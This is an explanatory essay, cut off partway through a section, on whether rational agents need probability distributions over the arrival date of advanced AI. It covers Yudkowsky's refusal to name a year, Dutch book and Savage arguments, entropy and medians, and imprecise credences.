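# Whether rational agents need a probability distribution over AI arrival dates, and how behaviour reveals a median forecast

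## What is the dispute over naming a year for advanced AI?

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability. Most people have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across nearly all mental work, though forecasters use different thresholds. Funders, governments and students choosing a career have reasons to want an estimate. The communities most worried about AI usually ask for a probability distribution over dates, which assigns some probability to every possible arrival date and some to "never".

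Some people decline to say what year they expect advanced AI to arrive, and the dispute is over whether that is reasonable. Declining is hardest to defend for people who call themselves Bayesians. A Bayesian holds that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and change with evidence as those laws prescribe. Someone who believes this and spends a career preparing for AGI seems to have little basis for claiming to have no probabilities about when it will come.

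The best-known person who refuses to name a year is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has written about AGI since the 1990s. His refusal is surprising because he did a good deal to popularise Bayesian reasoning among people who think about AI, and he half-jokingly takes credit for the custom of putting probability distributions on forecasts. He explained his position in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021) through an imagined conversation between a character with his own name and several opponents.

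### The 2021 dialogue

The dialogue's main target is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) a network would need to match a human brain, how many examples it would take to train it, and how much computation the training would require in total. She then used falling hardware prices and an allowance for better algorithms to estimate when someone could afford that computation. Her median was around 2050, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

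Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation cannot work. He argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need at each level of knowledge, and that only the first can be graphed neatly. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his figure for the human brain, by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive as predicted. In Yudkowsky's view, wider error bars would not have fixed the forecast, because Moravec had estimated the wrong quantity. Yudkowsky also notes that 2050 is thirty years after 2020, and that the writer Charles Platt observed long ago that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

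Yudkowsky has a character named "OpenPhil" protest that nobody has a better method, and that "A Bayesian needs a probability distribution from somewhere". (These lines are Yudkowsky's version of the other side, not Open Philanthropy's own words.) His answer is to throw the model out, so that it stops influencing anyone, and to expect no good advance information about timing until the end is in sight. This answer is incomplete, because he discards one source of probabilities but doesn't say where a Bayesian should get others.

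The OpenPhil character then asks whether Yudkowsky's implicit distribution has a median, a date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Yudkowsky replies that he has never tried to force his brain to produce a median year. He adds that this is no defence, because either he has some implicit distribution anyway or, to the extent that he does not act as if he had one, he "must be acting incoherently in self-defeating ways". Incoherence here means a clash among someone's beliefs or choices that works against their own ends, as when somebody cashes in a pension because AGI is near and begins a fifteen-year training because it is far off. He says that anyone who knows the laws of coherence will admit that making plans already involves weighting some futures more than others.

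The third exchange is with Humbali, a character whom Yudkowsky invented to argue badly. Humbali accuses him of having shorter timelines than Open Philanthropy and goes on to argue that any doubt about those timelines should push his median later. Yudkowsky calls the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and gives two reasons for avoiding it. He fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his unspoken intuitions, and that he would then rely on the stated probabilities instead. He also fears for other people's mental health, because AGI timelines have not been good for his own and others seem to him less resistant than he is. He nevertheless concedes that his outward behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

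The concession commits him only to the claim that AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2050, which is consistent with a median of 2026 or 2040. But elsewhere in the dialogue he talks as if he has a probability distribution in mind. He says that he shifts his timelines a little later because events tend to run slower than his guesses, and that he has "credible intervals" (ranges in which he thinks the truth probably lies) around his "own unspoken median". It is hard to do either without an underlying estimate.

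He also argues that a model solid enough to yield the number 2050 should yield bold predictions about the next few years, but this complaint seems weaker than his others. The OpenPhil character answers that giving a wide distribution doesn't require precise timing, and that his has a median too. That reply looks right. Anyone who thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive someday has a median, even if they know almost nothing, so having one is not a claim to knowledge. What remains of the complaint applies to calculations like Cotra's, where the number comes from a model and readers may credit it with the model's apparent rigour.

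### Having probabilities, making them precise, writing them down

The protest that a Bayesian needs a distribution from somewhere runs together three claims:

- A rational agent must have probabilities for when AGI will arrive.
- Those probabilities must be precise: one number for each date, not a range.
- The agent must write them down, or at least be able to state them on request.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject another. Yudkowsky accepts that he has probabilities, or ought to, but refuses to write them down. His two reasons are objections only to stating them. If stated numbers are worse than unspoken intuitions, those intuitions still guide his plans, and any harm that dates do to the people who hear them would occur even if the dates were perfectly accurate. Neither reason shows that a Bayesian can do without a distribution, and he does not claim that either does.

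He says little about precision. He admits that the probabilities he uses are intuitive and that he does not expect them to be very good, but each is still a single number, and he writes of "some implicit probability distribution", in the singular. Other philosophers would object to this because they allow imprecise credences, which represent a belief by a whole set of probability functions. Someone could then write down a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the chance of AGI by 2035 without having a single distribution, and there need be no fact about where in that range the belief sits.

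People can also publish a distribution just to show others how unsure they are, without thinking that rationality requires one. Other forecasts fall in between, naming years but giving no probabilities. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky calls this the more serious and sensible way to phrase an estimate, so he cannot be objecting to every statement that names a year.

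His advice to others is also less strict than his practice. Early in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he tells people who cannot find a model with narrow predictions to put some numerical distribution on their uncertainty, and to remember that it describes their ignorance and not a frequency in the world. Perhaps he thinks other people's stated numbers do less damage than his own would, but he doesn't explain the difference.

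### The terms, with an invented forecaster

Take a forecaster called Ruth, who at the end of 2026 holds the following beliefs about AGI. Ruth and her numbers are invented.

| Period | Probability that AGI arrives in it | F(t) at the end of it | Average probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| 2031–2035 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 2036–2040 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.024 |
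| 2041–2060 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.009 |
| After 2060 | 0.10 | approaches 0.90 | |
| Never | 0.10 | | |

F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by date t, which here means the end of year t. So F(2030) = 0.30 means Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Each such number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The whole table, including "never", is her distribution over dates. It is coarse because it doesn't specify how the probability is spread within each period.

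Ruth's median is 2035, because F(2035) = 0.50. The median is the 50% quantile; her 30% quantile is 2030 and her 80% quantile is 2060. She has no 95% quantile, because she gives a 10% chance to AGI never arriving and so her F(t) never exceeds 0.90. If she gave "never" more than half the probability, she would have no median either.

People sometimes ask for an expected date, which is the average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities. Ruth cannot calculate one because she gives "never" a probability of 0.10, and "never" is not a date. If she treats it as infinitely far away, the mean is infinite, as it would be for any probability above zero. She could average over only the futures in which AGI arrives, but that mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution she knows least about. If arrivals are spread evenly within each period up to 2060 and later arrivals average 2100,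 the mean is about 2044. If later arrivals average 2300, it is about 2066. Her median is 2035 in both cases, and this stability is the main reason for forecasters to quote medians.

The mode is the single most likely date, and it can differ from the median. Ruth's probability is densest in the years up to 2030, so her most likely year falls there, yet she thinks it more than twice as likely that AGI will not have come by the end of 2030 as that it will. This is normal for timelines, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but its possible arrival dates can stretch centuries into the future. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI emerging in 2027, and many readers took that year for their median. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

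Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ruth must choose between two projects, either of which is worthless if AGI arrives before she finishes. The short one ends in 2030 and has a utility of 6 if she finishes in time, and the long one ends in 2035 and has a utility of 10. The short project's expected utility is 0.70 × 6 = 4.2 and the long one's is 0.50 × 10 = 5, so she chooses the long one. A colleague with the same utilities, but with F(2030) = 0.50 and F(2035) = 0.75, gets expected utilities of 3 and 2.5 and chooses the short one.

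Ruth's distribution is explicit because she has written it down. If she hadn't, someone who saw her choose the long project, and who knew how much she valued both projects, could still work out that she thinks the probability of no AGI by the end of 2035 is at least 0.6 times the probability of no AGI by the end of 2030. Enough such observations would build up an implicit distribution, which an observer attributes to a person to explain their choices. Yudkowsky admits to having this sort of distribution. A single choice determines very little of it, and the observer must already know the person's utilities.

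### What explicit forecasts look like now

Many people publish numerical forecasts. In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord plotted his full probability distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval (the 10% to 90% quantiles) runs from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting "transformative AI", by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord repeated the median in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), and said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

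Like Yudkowsky, Ord thinks little of single-year forecasts. His example is a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks most people who heard "4 years" would understand something like three to five years. A policy maker who understood the whole distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive, which Ord considers a better summary than "4 years". Ord and Yudkowsky seem to agree about how little anyone knows, but Ord takes this as a reason to show the full distribution, while Yudkowsky takes it as a reason not to give a forecast.

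Kokotajlo's figures are now out of date. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group which revises its numbers every few months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at programming that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these quantiles for the same milestone:

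| Forecaster | 10% | 50% (median) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's row shows how lopsided these distributions can be. His median is about two and a half years after his 10% date, and his 90% date is more than forty years after his median.

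Three months later the group shortened its timelines again, by much more. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In even the most aggressive of their August model runs, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will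 arrive before 2028. This milestone is close to the one in Ord's example, for which Kokotajlo had given 27% by his peak year of 2028.

Stated medians can move later as well as earlier. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland's median for top-expert-level AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because the group had corrected errors in its model. A year after the November forecast, he was among those who gave at least a 35% chance of reaching the same milestone before 2028.

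Disagreement explains only part of the eleven-year gap between Ord's 2038 and the group's 2027. Timing explains some of it, since Ord gave his figure before METR's report. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and a forecaster who puts real probability on a slowdown should name a later median for what will happen. Wiblin reports that Ord considers forecasting what could happen, instead of what will, a common mistake about timelines.

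Forecasts also differ in which event they date. AI that can take over AI research need not beat experts at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this the main objection to the November update. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from there to superiority in fields where good training data may be hard to collect. If they are right, the evidence should make the median date for automated AI research much earlier and leave the median for AI that beats experts at everything else roughly unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50%, and lists six things that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point after which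 human decisions no longer matter, visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death.

Yudkowsky's concession has this problem too. In the dialogue he switches between the arrival of AGI and the end of the world, which he expects to happen at nearly the same time. Someone who accepts his "well before 2050" but expects decades between the two events would need to know which one he meant.

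## Does coherence require a probability for every date?

Yudkowsky conceded that if he does not act as though he has a probability distribution over AGI dates, he must be acting incoherently. His concession rests on about a century of work by mathematicians and philosophers. They proved that anyone who breaks certain rules can end up with bets that lose money whatever happens, or with choices that do not maximise expected utility under any set of probabilities. They proved less about dates than his concession suggests.

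### Betting on both sides of 2035

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made the first such argument in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently. Both measured a belief by the price a person would put on a bet. For a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2035 and nothing otherwise, a person's fair price is the one at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Someone whose fair price is $0.30 has, on this account, a credence of 0.30.

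Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the method to letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. John names a price for a bet that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick then decides who buys and who sells. If John thinks the event has a 25% chance and names $10, Patrick may make him sell a bet that he thinks is worth $25. If he names $40, he may have to buy the bet at that price. So he names $25. John need not have known that his probability was 0.25, since he only has to be prepared to act. Pawitan and Lee admit that the game is idealised. Real people have no exact price in mind, the sums must be small compared with their wealth, and John must expect Patrick to judge the event much as he does.

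Suppose an agent's fair prices are $0.30 for "AGI before 2035" and $0.60 for "AGI in 2035 or later, or never". A bookie buys both bets from the agent.

| | AGI before 2035 | AGI in 2035 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes in | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Agent pays on the first bet | $1.00 | $0 |
| Agent pays on the second bet | $0 | $1.00 |
| Agent's result | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The agent loses ten cents whatever happens, and the bookie doesn't need to know anything about AI. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two prices had added up to more than $1, the bookie would have sold both bets to the agent instead.

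The general result, the Dutch book theorem, concerns the three basic axioms of probability. No probability is below 0, a proposition that must be true has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. If a person's betting prices break any of these axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which one side is certain to lose.

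The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* constructs losing bets for each axiom in turn. Ruth, the invented forecaster, can illustrate the bets for the addition axiom. She gives AGI a probability of 0.30 for 2027–2030 and 0.20 for 2031–2035. Suppose she prices a $1 bet on "by the end of 2035" at $0.45 instead of $0.50. A bookie can guarantee her a five-cent loss by selling her $1 bets on the two shorter periods for a total of $0.50 and buying the longer bet from her for $0.45. If AGI arrives in either period, she collects $1 on one bet and pays $1 on another. If it arrives later or never, no bet pays out.

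The Dutch book theorem is a good reason to obey the probability axioms only if obeying them protects people from a guaranteed loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if a person's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. De Finetti called prices coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, so the two theorems together show that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the probability axioms.

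An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookie, and can always refuse to bet. They may even profit. The agent above would also think it fair to *buy* both bets for a total of $0.90, and would then collect $1 for certain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it looks like an equally good argument for being incoherent. He blocks this argument by supposing that people accept any bet they consider fair or better than fair. A coherent agent will then also pay $0.90 for a certain dollar, so incoherence still exposes an agent to extra losses without offering any extra gains.

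The remaining option is to refuse to bet. Some philosophers have imagined a person who cannot refuse, because they must post prices and let an opponent choose which side to take. Life is a little like this, since everyone must either save for old age or not. But usually no opponent is there to exploit a clash between someone's pension and their career plans, so the clash need not lead to anything like a sure loss.

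Ramsey and de Finetti thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which seems a better account of what is wrong with it. The two bets on 2035 are together worth exactly a dollar, so an agent who prices the pair at $0.90 has valued the same thing at two prices. That is a mistake whether or not anyone exploits it. But a person who has no price for either bet has not made this mistake, and the Dutch book theorem gives no reason to think they must have one.

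### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage reached a stronger conclusion than Ramsey and de Finetti because he assumed more. They asked for prices on particular bets, whereas Savage assumed that a person has preferences among acts of every kind and asked what those preferences would look like if they were rational.

He described a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. States are the possibilities that the person cannot control, which here are the possible arrival dates and "never". Outcomes are what the person ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to each state: starting a long medical training, for example, might lead to a full career if AGI comes late and an unfinished degree if it comes soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out Savage's six main conditions, which in plain words are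 these:

- **Ordering.** Given any two acts, the person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- **The sure-thing principle.** In comparing two acts, they ignore the states in which both acts have the same outcome.
- **State neutrality.** If they prefer one outcome to another, they do so whichever state occurs (doubtful for money, which may be worth less after AGI).
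- **Independence from the prize.** If they would sooner stake $100 on AGI before 2035 than on rain tomorrow, they would sooner stake a holiday on it too.
- **Some preference.** They are not indifferent between everything.
- **Fine division.** They can divide the possibilities into pieces so unlikely that changing the outcome in any one piece, however good or bad the change, would not reverse a strict preference. Imagining a long enough run of coin tosses supplies such pieces.

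Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had a single probability function P over the states and a utility function u over the outcomes, and ranked every act f by its expected utility:

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all the states s.

He needed one further condition to cover infinitely many outcomes. P is unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

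Savage derived numerical probabilities from preferences alone by defining "more likely" in terms of choice. If Ruth would rather stake a prize on AGI arriving by the end of 2030 than on a coin landing heads twice in a row, she considers AGI by then more likely than two heads, so her probability is above 0.25. If she would rather stake the prize on a single head, her probability is below 0.5. Comparing the AGI bet with bets on longer runs of tosses narrows the range as far as anyone likes. Savage assumes that a person has preferences about bets on every date, so this procedure gives a probability for every date, which the Dutch book argument could not do.

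Most of the controversy has been about the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee explain it with a horse race, and their example carries over to dates:

| Bet | AGI before 2030 | AGI in 2030–2039 | AGI in 2040 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Someone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. The last column is the same within each pair, so only the first two columns can matter. (Savage's own illustration was a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrats won, and so buys it now. As Pawitan and Lee point out, he is comparing only two acts, so the story better illustrates the simpler rule that an act which is better in every state is better.)

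In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais found that many people break the rule without embarrassment. Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on the rest. If tickets 35–100 now pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Savage revised his first reaction to Allais's problem to fit the axioms, which shows that he meant them as rules for correcting choices, not as a description of how people choose. The example gives little help to someone who wants to do without probabilities for AGI, because the chances in Allais's lottery are known and the argument is over how to combine them with the prizes.

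Two other difficulties matter more for timelines. The first is that Savage calls any assignment of outcomes to states an act, and his theory requires a rational person to have preferences over all possible acts, including absurd ones. One such act would give Ruth "a forty-year career that AGI never interrupts" in the state where AGI arrives in 2028. It is hard to see why a rational person should have preferences about such an act, but Savage's proof fails without them.

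The sure-thing principle is also reasonable only when the acts don't affect how likely the states are. That holds for someone choosing a pension, but not for someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause in AI development, who hopes to change the arrival date. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 avoids both difficulties but doesn't guarantee a unique probability function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. Two observers could therefore fit a campaigner's choices equally well and infer different medians. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is right, because only excessively strong conditions on preferences could force a unique answer.

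### What "as if" leaves out

Savage's conclusion is about a pattern in choices, so it would be true of someone who had never heard of probability, calculated nothing and could not state a single credence, as long as their choices had the right structure. A person can therefore satisfy all of his conditions and truthfully say that they have no year in mind, which fits Yudkowsky's position.

The implicit distribution may also fail to describe the person's beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that Savage's theorem does not show that it describes them. They observe that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. In their example, Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, takes a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves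 his preferences among actions unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, yet he continues to keep her safe. Savage's method still assigns him his old probabilities, which no longer describe what he believes. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes the same objection to inferring actual degrees of belief from constructed probabilities.

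Savage's P is the only *probability* function that fits a person's preferences when they maximise expected utility. A further objection, which Lyle Zynda noted in 2000, is that numbers which are not probabilities can fit the same preferences under some other rule for turning beliefs into choices. Meacham and Weisberg's example replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Ruth's 0.30 for AGI by 2030 becomes −0.57, her 0.50 for 2035 becomes 0, and her 0.80 for 2060 becomes 3. These numbers break all three axioms, but they keep every event in the same order, and a suitably adjusted rule turns them into the same choices.

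Zynda concluded that only the order of likelihood is real and that the sizes of the numbers are a matter of notation. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much, because people consider some things *much* more likely than others, and these differences help explain how long they hesitate over a choice.

The objection matters little for medians, though. Ruth's median is 2035 because she considers "AGI by the end of 2035" just as likely as its negation, and the two stay equal under any rescaling that preserves order. Saying that Yudkowsky's median falls before 2050 means only that he considers arrival before 2050 more likely than arrival later or never, which Zynda could accept.

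The usual reply to both objections is that credences are whatever best explains a person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* give a version of this reply, on which the probabilities from Savage's theorem might in principle be unrelated to the person's beliefs, but the best explanation of the person's preferences is that the probabilities reflect those beliefs. People often reason this way, as when a woman bets on a football team and her friends infer that she was confident it would win.

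Meacham and Weisberg answer that expected utility is often not the best explanation of what people do. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. People who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room to avoid touching one. Psychologists have other models that predict such choices better. Defining credences as the numbers that Savage's method produces would mean that people who break his axioms have no credences at all. For everyone else, "maximise expected utility" would no longer be advice, because they already do it.

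This seems right as an objection to inferring beliefs directly from behaviour, but we can still treat behaviour as evidence about beliefs, alongside what people say and what surprises them. Yudkowsky needs only this for his concession that his behaviour *seems* to reveal a median before 2050. He could be wrong about that, as Holmes's friends would be wrong about Holmes.

Some philosophers would prefer to justify the probability axioms without appealing to behaviour. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that Dutch books and representation theorems both connect beliefs to preferences, which may fall outside the scope of a theory of what to believe. Joyce argued in 1998 that beliefs should obey the axioms for the sake of accuracy, without mentioning bets. But, as Easwaran points out, Joyce's argument does not connect those beliefs to what the person does,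 so it does not help an observer infer a median from someone's behaviour.

### Does doubt push the median later?

None of these arguments determines which distribution a person should have. Ruth's median is 2035 and her colleague's is 2030, and both are coherent. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive on 1 March 2031 is also coherent, as is someone who expects to wait 50,000 years. Coherence rules out some forecasts, such as an F(t) that falls as t increases, but a coherent forecast can still be very wrong.

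In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's invented opponent, Humbali, argues that probability theory also requires uncertain forecasters to move their forecasts later. He notes that a forecaster with a median well before 2050 puts more probability on each of the coming years than Open Philanthropy does, so the forecast has lower entropy, meaning it is less spread out. To the extent that the forecaster might be wrong, Humbali says, the distribution should move towards maximum entropy, and therefore towards later dates. Yudkowsky wrote the character after meeting someone who was puzzled, and even offended, that Yudkowsky did not shift his views towards Open Philanthropy's in proportion to his own uncertainty.

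Humbali's arithmetic is correct, at least for simple cases. In an exponential distribution, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, if it has not arrived already, is always the same. Its entropy is 1 + ln(median / ln 2), with the median in years and the answer in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Three such distributions compare as follows:

| Median wait | Entropy | Chance of AGI within 30 years | Chance of AGI within 1,000 years |
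|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.7 nats | 87.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 years | 4.8 nats | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 years | 12.2 nats | 0.04% | 1.4% |

The last row is Yudkowsky's counterexample. He suggests that somebody who knew almost nothing might reach this forecast by reasoning that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so perhaps it will take about as long again. By Humbali's measure, this is by far the humblest of the three forecasts. But it implies near certainty that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, and Humbali has to admit that anyone who announced that would sound overconfident.

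A distribution that is very spread out over years can still be very concentrated on one answer to a particular question. For the question "Will AGI arrive within 1,000 years?", the 50,000-year forecast has an entropy of only 0.07 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty answer. The ranking in the table also depends on counting in years. People who say "ten years, give or take a factor of three" are thinking in multiples, which means spreading their uncertainty over the logarithm of the waiting time. On that scale, all three distributions have exactly the same entropy, about 1.58 nats, because a later median shifts the curve without changing its shape. Even when counting in years, there is always a later median with higher entropy, so Humbali's rule doesn't pick out any median.

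Humbali tries to stop at a median of 30 years. A longer median would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and a shorter one that it probably will, and he considers both claims overconfident. But the same reasoning would justify a median of 10 years or 200, because a forecast is most uncertain about whether AGI will arrive by its own median date.

Doubt can move a median, but only by way of what the doubter thinks will happen if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts a model with a 10-year median, and then decides that there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong and some other one is right. If both are exponential, the combined median depends on the alternative:

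- With a 5-year alternative, it moves earlier, to 8.6 years.
- With a 30-year alternative, it moves later, to 12 years.
- With a 50,000-year alternative, it moves later, to about 14 years.

So a valid argument for a later median must give a reason to put more weight on later dates in particular, and the forecaster must not have already taken that reason into account, since it would then count twice. Yudkowsky adds time because events run slower than his guesses, and this passes the test because his errors have a known direction. So does the part of Lifland's 2025 shift that came from correcting the AI Futures Project's model. In both cases, somebody learned which way they had been wrong, which Yudkowsky calls "a more difficult affair" than worrying that one might be wrong.

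Other people's forecasts can also be a reason to change one's own. Yudkowsky won't move towards Open Philanthropy's date because he rejects the reasoning behind it and does not regard its defenders as his equals on the subject. A reader who thought more highly of Cotra's report could sensibly have moved towards 2050, but because of the evidence in it, not because of entropy. Under Humbali's rule, Cotra would also have had to move her own median beyond 2050.

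### Comparing any two bets

All of this assumes that the forecaster already has a complete distribution. Suppose instead that Ruth had settled on only two numbers, F(2030) = 0.30 and F(2040) = 0.62. Since F(t) can't fall, F(2035) would have to lie between them. If she said nothing more about 2035, no bookie could exploit her, because she would have named no price at which to trade on that date.

Savage's first condition requires her to prefer one of any two bets or be exactly indifferent between them. She must therefore compare a prize if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 with the same prize if a coin lands heads, and do the same for every other date and game of chance. Her answers would then fix F(2035) to any number of decimal places. Ramsey and de Finetti made a similar assumption when they gave each person a single price for buying or selling a bet.

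Pawitan and Lee allow that people may have thought too little about some acts to have explicit preferences about them. They don't expect this to bother statisticians, and Savage advised against theories that leave such gaps. But Ruth may be sure that she would rather bet on AGI by the end of 2035 than on two heads in a row, and would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on AGI, yet have no answer when the alternative is heads on a single toss. Her existing answers are consistent, so she is irrational only if rationality requires her to answer every such question.

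## Must those probabilities be single numbers?

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a game in which many people, like Ruth, break Savage's axioms because they don't know the odds.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The player chooses between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4.

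| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one in three for bet 1 and two in three for bet 4. No single probability function fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must think red more likely than black. If they also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, they must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow". Since yellow is in both, they must then think black more likely than red.

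These choices break the sure-thing principle, since both bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn. Allais's players broke it too, but they knew every probability in the lottery. Ellsberg's players are more like someone guessing when AGI will arrive, because they didn't know all the probabilities.

A set of probability functions can explain the choices. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so bet 2 has an expected payoff between $0 and $67, and bet 3 between $33 and $100. Bets 1 and 4 have fixed expected payoffs of $33 and $67. A player who judges every bet by its lowest expected payoff will choose bets 1 and 4. But the choices don't prove that the player's beliefs are imprecise, because a player could think black exactly as likely as red and dislike betting on unknown odds.

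### A range of medians

Someone with imprecise credences considers one event more likely than another only if every probability function in their set assigns it a higher probability. Suppose Ruth replaces her single distribution over AGI dates with a set that runs from an early distribution to a late one, with her old distribution in between.

| Distribution | F(2031) | F(2035) | F(2050) | Median |
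|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 2031 |
| Ruth's old one | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2035 |
| Latest | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2050 |

Her credence in AGI by the end of 2035 now runs from 0.27 to 0.70. This fits the coin-toss comparisons she was sure of, which put it between 0.25 and 0.75. She still thinks AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2030. She does not consider arrival by the end of 2040 more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. If she regards every distribution in the set as admissible, her medians range from 2031 to 2050, and she has no single median.

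This range differs from an ordinary forecast interval such as Toby Ord's 80% interval, which comes from one distribution with one median. Ruth is not claiming that AGI will probably arrive between 2031 and 2050, and the two extreme distributions in her set each give those years less than a 40% chance. She is also not guessing what number she would settle on after more thought. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, distinguishes imprecision from both wide error bars and an expectation of changing one's mind, since a person can have either and still hold a precise credence today.

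Yudkowsky's concession that his median seems to fall "well before 2050" would also be true of someone who held several distributions with medians ranging from 2027 to 2040, so it doesn't commit him to a single distribution.

### The case for a range

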